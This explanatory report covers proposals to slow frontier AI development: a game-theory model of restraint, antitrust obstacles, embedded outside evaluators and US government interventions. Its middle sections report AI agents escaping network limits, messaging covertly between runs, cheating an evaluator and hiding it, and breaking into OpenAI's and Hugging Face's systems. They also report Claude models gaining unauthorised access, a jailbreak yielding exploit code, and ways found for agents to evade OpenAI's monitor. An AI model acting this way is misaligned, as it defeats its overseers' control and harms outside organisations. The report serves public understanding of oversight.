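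Two developments changed his view. AI began advancing much faster around the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He worries that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Today's models are also far more useful to study, so he expects even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger. By "pacing" he means that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe and let outsiders confirm it.

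His plan has three steps:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier developer gives outside assessors continuing access, close to that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. *Democratic coordination.* Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. *Global coordination.* Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports that these would start with a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

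Of the three steps, only the first binds anyone, and it binds only Anthropic, by its own promise. Amodei asks governments to require the same of the other companies. Such a promise gives outsiders information but does not slow anything down. The other two steps would slow things down, but they depend on rivals and governments.

Altman and Elon Musk agreed with Amodei almost at once, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, soon did too. Altman had been moving in this direction since July. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that he paused OpenAI's model training after the break-in and later said the industry "may have to pace the rate of AI development". But none of the three matched Amodei's offer with a limit on his own company's progress, and The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk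 rally behind call* (2026) notes that it was unclear how far any of the companies would go.

In July, 1,386 people who work at frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing down together.

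### Could rivals slow down without an agreement?

If each company fears a catastrophe enough, all of them might hold back without any formal pact. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models when this would happen. At every moment, two firms each choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction *g* of full speed. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms face some risk of a disaster that permanently ends their profits, which are all they care about.

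When the risk is low, both firms race. When it is high, mutual racing is no longer stable, and both can hold back. In between, either pattern can persist, so each firm's behaviour depends on what it expects the other to do.

The simplest version of the model has a constant risk *λ* of disaster per year whenever the firms are ahead of safety research. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate *α* and its rival's progress lowers them at rate *β*, so if both race, both firms' profits grow at rate *α* − *β*. Keeping level with safety research is worth more to them than racing when

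*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

Holding back pays for the firms only if the yearly risk of disaster from racing is at least as large as the profit growth they would give up. Suppose profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race, and safety research moves at half of full speed. If the firms slowed to match safety research, profits would grow by 5% a year, so holding back would pay only if racing carried at least a 5% yearly risk of disaster. Most people would want the firms to slow down at a much lower risk, because they stand to lose much more than a company's profits.

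*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that a shared catastrophe hurts the winner and the loser alike, so it doesn't affect a developer's choice between going first and going second, and only the fear of coming second remains. The two models differ mainly over whether one developer's restraint makes the disaster less likely. Restraint achieves nothing if a rival will build the dangerous system anyway, but it may achieve a great deal if the rival is watching and will hold back too.

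In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing pattern, the leader pauses while the follower keeps racing until it catches up. A careful company therefore gives the world about as much extra time as its lead, and none if it is behind. Anthropic made much the same point about itself in an essay on AI that builds its own successors, writing that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is".

The model also gives a reason to take Amodei's first step seriously. In the model, restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest abilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone reacts. Evaluators inside every laboratory would shorten that delay, even if they had no power to stop anything. If only Anthropic has evaluators, they can reassure its rivals, but Anthropic learns nothing about what those rivals are hiding.

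### Competition law

A formal agreement to slow down could break the law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, whatever the justification. For example, if the only two bakeries in a town agree to bake less bread, a court will not consider their reasons. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause has the same form, because competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products.

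The risk depends on how the companies design the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. Felstead compares several versions:

- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and so little legal risk, but the others may not follow.
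- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend. One company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.
- If the companies commit to one another directly, a court might condemn the pact without hearing their reasons.

The features that make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence that the companies have made an illegal agreement.

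Safety may not be much of a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead concedes that a court might be more lenient with AI companies, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from them. But a company's lawyers have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

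About a week after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI down. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that the agreement made their subscriptions less valuable, but do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one. Public support for the same idea is weak evidence of a pact, but the suit gives executives a reason to say less.

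The government could remove the obstacle in several ways. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce competition law, could issue guidance on which kinds of pause they would judge under the rule of reason. Guidance would need no new statute, and the agencies have opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors. But state attorneys general could still sue, since federal enforcement policy does not bind them. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration* (Felstead, 2025) also surveys "safe harbours", legal protections for companies that meet set conditions.

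The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The headline indicates that the administration suspected them of trying to protect their lead. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. The suspicion is reasonable, because companies that may lawfully discuss how fast to release products can easily go on to discuss what to charge for them. Felstead opposes a general exemption and wants a narrow one with conditions.

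He thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop at specified danger thresholds, though he considers one unlikely in the near term. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. The law would also bind companies that refused to join a pact, which no antitrust exemption can do.

### Who should set the pace?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) argues that company leaders should not decide any of this. He accepts that Amodei is sincere and that all three steps could be good ideas. But he argues that they all benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race when Amodei proposed them, and that Anthropic can revise them whenever they get in its way. He also observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public.

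Karpf's best evidence is Amodei's own comparison with banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks. Karpf replies that the supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He expects outside evaluators without that backing to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

Others suspect Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares his proposals to letting makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for cheap generic copies.

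The best reply is that Amodei has asked for much of what Karpf wants. He called on governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier developer, and according to the Washington Examiner, he also wants the federal government to have the power to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. Karpf is therefore unfair to say that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself. The fact that Anthropic would benefit from a rule is not an argument against it either. When every firm cuts safety because the others do, common rules can leave all the firms better off and the public safer. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues find that giving firms a way to commit themselves can improve welfare in some of the situations they model.

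This answers the charge of self-interest better than it answers the question of who decides. A useful test of each proposal is whether it would still bind Anthropic when Anthropic wanted to go faster. A federal power to block unsafe models would pass. Limits on models that anyone can download would fail because Anthropic does not release its models that way, so legislators should want evidence for such limits from someone other than Anthropic. Embedded evaluators pass only if a law requires them, since a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can also ask them to leave.

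## Can outside evaluators working inside a company hold it to account?

Embedded evaluators are the only part of Amodei's plan that has begun. In October 2026 Anthropic started giving a team from METR access much like an employee's, and in November OpenAI agreed to narrower terms with four organisations. These evaluators can learn a great deal, and METR has already publicly disagreed with Anthropic based on what it saw. But none of them can stop a company from acting, and each company keeps some control over what the public learns.

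### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests got around the limits on their network access and exchanged messages between runs that should have been separate. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the agents also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and Hugging Face's, all without a person directing the individual steps.

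METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test, rather than to steal the answers. So the incident didn't require agents that set out to harm anyone.

OpenAI had evidence of a serious failure from May, when engineers first saw unauthorised traffic, but did not recognise the failure until the July audit. All this happened during internal training and testing, so a rule that covered only model releases would not have caught it.

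The UN's scientific panel devoted its first thematic brief, published on September 21, to the incident. The panel concluded that stopping these agents does not guarantee that people can keep control of more capable ones. It also warned that today's safeguards may fail once AI systems can understand and plan around them.

An outside evaluator working inside OpenAI would not necessarily have done better, since the engineers who missed the significance of the traffic already had an employee's access. An evaluator can add time and a reason to look. An engineer who sees something odd usually has other work to finish, while an evaluator's job is to follow it up.

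Outside evaluators who inspect a company only once or twice a year can also miss an entire incident, even if each inspection is thorough. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models to assess the risks from AI agents inside each company. The assessment covered the four weeks to March 16, so it ended before OpenAI's engineers saw the first signs of trouble.

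Anthropic already had roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own tests, but it searched them only after OpenAI's disclosure of the incident prompted it to. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet from an outside contractor's test environment and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

### Why testing the finished model comes too late

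Until recently, outsiders often tested only a model's final checkpoint, the version saved at the end of training, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems secretly work against their developers, argues that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes three limits of testing only the final checkpoint.

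Some of the worst harm could occur while only the company is using the model. A misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend, might start running copies of itself without permission or corrupt the training of its successor. The danger also depends on company procedures that testing the model alone does not reveal, such as whether monitors cover every use of the model and what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would.

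A food inspector who tasted only the dishes a restaurant sent out would have the same problem. The food might be excellent that day, but the inspector would learn nothing about the fridge or what the cooks do when nobody is watching.

Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published this argument, so it stood to gain from persuading people. But the point about timing doesn't depend on Apollo's motives, because the incident took place during training and testing, and an evaluator who arrived just before release would have been months late. Final tests are still useful for finding out what customers could do with a model.

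The argument also implies that evaluators need a lot of access. To judge how a company trains a model, they have to see earlier checkpoints, training records and the alarms its monitors raised, and talk to the people who did the work. Apollo therefore asks for access equivalent to an employee's.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Instead, evaluators will see that material and give the public their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people from METR received Anthropic equipment and workspace. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

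OpenAI divided the work among four organisations, listed in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model improves by trial and reward. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will review OpenAI's own tests for deception and manipulation. Goodfire will examine the internal workings of models during training.

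The table compares the main terms. The terms on OpenAI's side come mostly from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), because each organisation negotiated its own.

| Term | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six from Apollo; OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends |
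| Duration | Continuing, by Amodei's pledge | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Access | "Employee-like" use of internal tools and systems | Selected models, records and staff, depending on the assessment |
| Funding | METR takes no payment but accepts free use of Claude | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers its computing and workspace |
| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic can't veto its conclusions | Apollo will publish two reports; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
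| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can ask Apollo and Transluce to remove confidential information |
| Who can end it | Anthropic can withdraw the access | Apollo's and Transluce's pilots lapse unless OpenAI agrees to more |

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, emphasised that Anthropic can't silence METR. This is true of METR's conclusions, but Anthropic has more control over the evidence METR publishes for them. In METR's first assessment under deep access, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which includes almost everything an evaluator learns inside a company. METR's safeguard is its right to reveal that Anthropic removed something and whether METR's findings depended on it. Apollo and Transluce have similar rights at OpenAI. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it essential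 to its pilot.

Evaluators have a harder time publishing what employees tell them. Suppose an OpenAI engineer mentions to Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

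Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model but can't publish results about such models. This is a more serious weakness, because the public case for embedding evaluators is that the most dangerous period may come before release.

OpenAI's terms are better than they look in one respect, though, because Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which has the authority to halt a release but may not use it. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee. METR has broader access at Anthropic but no equivalent body to report to, because Anthropic's trustees have no clear authority to halt a release.

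### Altman's promise

On September 12 Altman pledged that independent evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access". The November terms fall well short of this. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts its team, Apollo must inform OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

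This restriction could matter more than the lack of documents. An employee who thinks a manager has suppressed a warning is unlikely to raise it with an evaluator who has to tell the company first. In May 2026 a few engineers had noticed the relevant evidence, and an evaluator would probably have learned of it most easily by talking to them.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI and Transluce plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

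It is reasonable for a company to start small, because an outsider with full access to a frontier developer could leak secrets worth billions of dollars, and OpenAI had no experience managing that risk. But Altman did not qualify his promise in this way. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House Accord, a set of company pledges that includes working with outside auditors or evaluators, and did not mention Altman's stronger promise. He still welcomes the pilots because nobody was forcing OpenAI to accept them, and he thinks OpenAI chose credible partners.

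He is less sure about Goodfire's role. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, and he thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Such work may make models safer, but it is more like hiring a specialist than submitting to an inspection.

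### What METR found at Anthropic

METR had criticised Anthropic before it began working inside the company. In May 2026, after reviewing Anthropic's report on the risk from automated AI research, METR (2026) wrote that it did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion". Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's own research had also shown that people answer such surveys inaccurately.

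In October METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, a reason that weakens as models improve. They gave less credit to its safeguards and alignment training.

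The outside evaluators called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Because of examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed this review or redacted any part of it, but it removed nothing.

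In its November 5 assessment, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

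One important measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. METR estimated that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Other ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said the drop could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to tests than other companies' models. METR still judged that progress had roughly doubled in speed, at least on well-specified tasks.

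METR also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times what it was. Anthropic's threshold is a factor of two, so small changes in the estimates could change the conclusion about whether the company has crossed it.

A companion review shows how inside access can correct a company's public account. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the effect of AI on the pace of its research below a factor of two. The company expressed less certainty in the confidential version that METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. But the company also wrote there that the overall effect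 might plausibly exceed a factor of two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Nobody outside could have reached that judgment from the public version of the August report, because it left out the supporting figures.

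Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in the larger assessment. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, and wrote that some of the missing material was hard even to describe without revealing it. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would keep progress from accelerating further. This may be METR's most alarming conclusion, and outsiders can do little to check it without the missing evidence.

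In the spring pilot at four companies, by contrast, METR reported that no redaction had removed anything important to its conclusions, with exceptions noted in the report. The review that Anthropic could have vetoed in October was also published in full. The heaviest redactions came after METR had gained deeper access and Anthropic had given up its veto over the conclusions. The most likely reason is that METR was now studying what makes AI research faster, and rivals could use the findings. But a company hiding evidence against itself could give the same reason, and readers of the published version couldn't tell the difference.

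### Is METR independent enough?

The writer SE Gyges rejected METR's arrangement with Anthropic in September, a month before Anthropic announced that METR's access had begun. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to hold the company to account.

The objection about independence begins with METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges points out that the rules for financial auditors would treat such close personal relationships as conflicts of interest, and suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly.

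Money creates other ties. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, the units of text by which these companies charge for their models. Gyges estimates that such tokens are worth millions of dollars. METR is also indirectly linked to Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors have invested in the company. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR grew out of an organisation that Coefficient funded, and later received $10 million from another Coefficient-funded programme, at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that Coefficient expected the RAND money to reach METR but acknowledges having no proof.

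METR's best answer is its record of criticizing Anthropic. It disputed the company's reasoning in May, called another part of the company's case far from adequate in October, and publicly questioned in November whether the company had described its own progress fairly. An evaluator trying to please its host would hardly have done this. The record doesn't fully answer Gyges, because friendship is more likely to soften a judgment than to reverse it. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, and nobody outside can know whether a stranger with the same evidence would have agreed.

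Anthropic's criteria require that evaluators hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial part. Operational independence is harder for any evaluator, because none can study a model without the developer's permission. Still, METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among its partners. Losing one of them would hurt METR but wouldn't force it to close.

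Gyges's point about staffing follows from the numbers. METR has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. Answering one question about one company took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about half a year's work for one person, and METR has now taken on work inside OpenAI as well. METR staff have previously argued that companies' reluctance to share information limits outside evaluation more than METR's size does. This was probably true when companies shared little, but it will become less true as they share more.

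Gyges is right about authority, since Anthropic can withdraw METR's access, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor. METR's staff must be aware of this as they work, though there is no sign that it has softened their findings. METR has tried to correct the belief that it officially oversees AI companies. Amodei, not METR, made the stronger claim, citing bank supervisors as a precedent.

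### What evaluators can change without authority

Evaluators can still change what a company does. In October METR reported on a three-week test of the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. One METR researcher and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, ran the test and found several ways for an agent to evade the system. When they began, OpenAI was not monitoring any of its reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI has since reported that it monitors every run for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

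This was a real gain, and OpenAI made the change without being ordered to, though it already had strong reason to after the summer's break-in. Companies will probably accept advice of this kind because better monitoring protects them too. There is less reason to expect them to accept advice that would make them give up a release or fall behind competitors.

When a company doesn't want to listen, evaluators have to rely on other people to react. AP (2026) reported METR's November findings the same day, and NPR describes how they prompted calls for new regulation. So evaluators can force a company to explain itself, but accountability also requires that someone can face consequences, and these have to come from investors, customers, employees or the state.

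Publication is also slow compared with the research it describes. METR's view on whether Anthropic's July models had crossed the warning threshold was published on November 5, sixteen weeks after the date Anthropic's claim applied to. If Jaffe and Sherburn's recent trend held over those weeks, the best models became more than twice as efficient at choosing experiments before the public learned of the disagreement.

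Continuing access could shorten the delay considerably, because evaluators who find something alarming can tell the company's managers the same day. The managers then decide what to do. If they disagree with the evaluators, METR can publish its conclusion with whatever evidence Anthropic allows it to release, or it can leave and lose access to what it was monitoring.

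## What power has the US government used over frontier developers?

The US government can stop a danger, at least for a while, whereas outside evaluators can only report it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that led the company to withdraw its two most capable models from all customers worldwide, although Congress had never passed a law for that purpose.

The same year, the White House set up a voluntary review of new models, asked OpenAI to hold one back, and persuaded six companies to sign a safety accord. The Pentagon, meanwhile, was in court defending its decision to label Anthropic a security risk. Officials used powers they already had or acted without any legal power, so these episodes are a fair guide to what a government could do if transformative AI arrived before any new law.

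### The June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs several agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government up to 30 days' access before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The government helps choose those partners, and one aim is to let operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences early.

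The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the order covers, using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. A model would not be covered just because it could help someone make a biological weapon or worked secretly against its own developer. The order also does not give anyone the power to halt a training run or limit how a company uses a model internally.

Trump cited no particular statute for the order, only his general authority under the Constitution and the laws. That is enough to direct federal agencies, but not to impose a permit system on private companies. Just Security argued that the courts would immediately frustrate any attempt to impose one without a plausible statutory basis. The order avoids this problem by stating that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) credits David Sacks, the White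 House's chief AI adviser, with keeping licensing out because he feared that the biggest laboratories would capture the regulator.

The 30 days look more like a political compromise than an estimate of how long testing takes. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that a draft in May allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. METR later needed eleven weeks to answer one question about Anthropic. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review may be too short to find the risks, and that major developers may decline to take part.

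### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A week after the order, on June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Anthropic gave Mythos only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. They got Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Officials tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

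At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model without a licence. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, and the ban covered some of its own staff, so it switched both models off for everyone. Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, called the order the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

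According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had described their evidence only verbally. Anthropic said that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product from hundreds of millions of people, and that applying that standard to everyone would essentially stop new frontier models.

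On June 26 the government let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models after 18 days. Anthropic restored Fable the next day. By then it had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though the filter also blocked more harmless requests than before. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists what the company promised the government: early access to important models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a voluntary industry standard. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the result as a fragile truce.

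Anthropic's tests suggest that the jailbreak did not justify the ban. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but others who have the Amazon report could repeat the tests. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

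The controls are easier to defend as an attempt to buy time. An official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Trump's order had given agencies until July 2 to prioritise their cyber defences, and the controls ended two days earlier, though this may be a coincidence. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, people still dispute what prompted the controls, and some blame Anthropic for sharing a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without the White House's permission.

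### Is using a model an export?

The legal basis for the ban was weak. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling one company that it now needs a licence to export something. The department cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but applied the ban to foreigners of every nationality. It also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

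Neither provision settles whether someone who types a question into Fable has received an export. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But a Fable user receives only an answer, not the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Commerce has also treated cloud computing, which works similarly, as a service outside these rules.

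Commerce could reply that a rival can learn the technology behind a model through "distillation", which means asking the model a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of this. But a skilled programmer can reconstruct some of a program's source code from the finished program, and the rules don't treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. By that comparison, the possibility of distillation isn't enough to make giving such a person access to a model an export.

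The company Legion Legaltech challenged the ban in court on June 23, and the government lifted it a week later. Eighteen days is very little time for a court to decide whether such a ban is legal. A government can therefore stop a model on a doubtful legal theory and lift the ban before a judge has to rule on that theory.

The government would have a stronger case if it controlled the weights, since handing those over probably does release technology. But controlling the weights would not stop customers from using a model over the internet. The June ban also did not cover everything inside Anthropic. American employees could still have used both models for research, including on the next model.

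### The request to OpenAI

Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, not because the administration had become stricter in general.

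This was only a request and had no legal force. OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it gave about 20 companies access. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved each of them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had told the government about the partners' participation. OpenAI added that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default". The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8.

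OpenAI could have refused, but Anthropic had declined a similar request about two weeks earlier, and all of its customers had lost access to its best models. After that, a polite request from the White House could put almost as much pressure on a company as an order.

A review of releases can also miss problems that arise inside a developer. While officials were deciding who could use GPT-5.6, agents in OpenAI's internal tests were already escaping their limits.

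### Is this de facto licensing?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, thinks these acts add up to a licensing system in practice. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the center in August, he argued that no single step creates a licence, but together they let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He sees the export controls as an implicit threat behind every later request. He repeated the licensing description in October on the legal site Lawfare, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* (Conner, 2026), where he asked which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether companies may still share models with other governments.

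People with quite different politics agree that the June order amounted to a preapproval requirement. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, called it a de facto and involuntary "preapproval regime". Lutnick's own words support this view. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) quotes him as saying that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

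There is a good case against this reading. The order is voluntary and explicitly disclaims licensing, and the Congressional Research Service also describes it as stopping short of licensing. A week after Trump signed it, Anthropic released Fable without waiting for permission, which would be illegal under a real licensing system. The government restricted only two companies' models, each for less than three weeks, and gave a security reason that applied to both. Emergency interventions in one unusual month don't necessarily amount to a permanent system.

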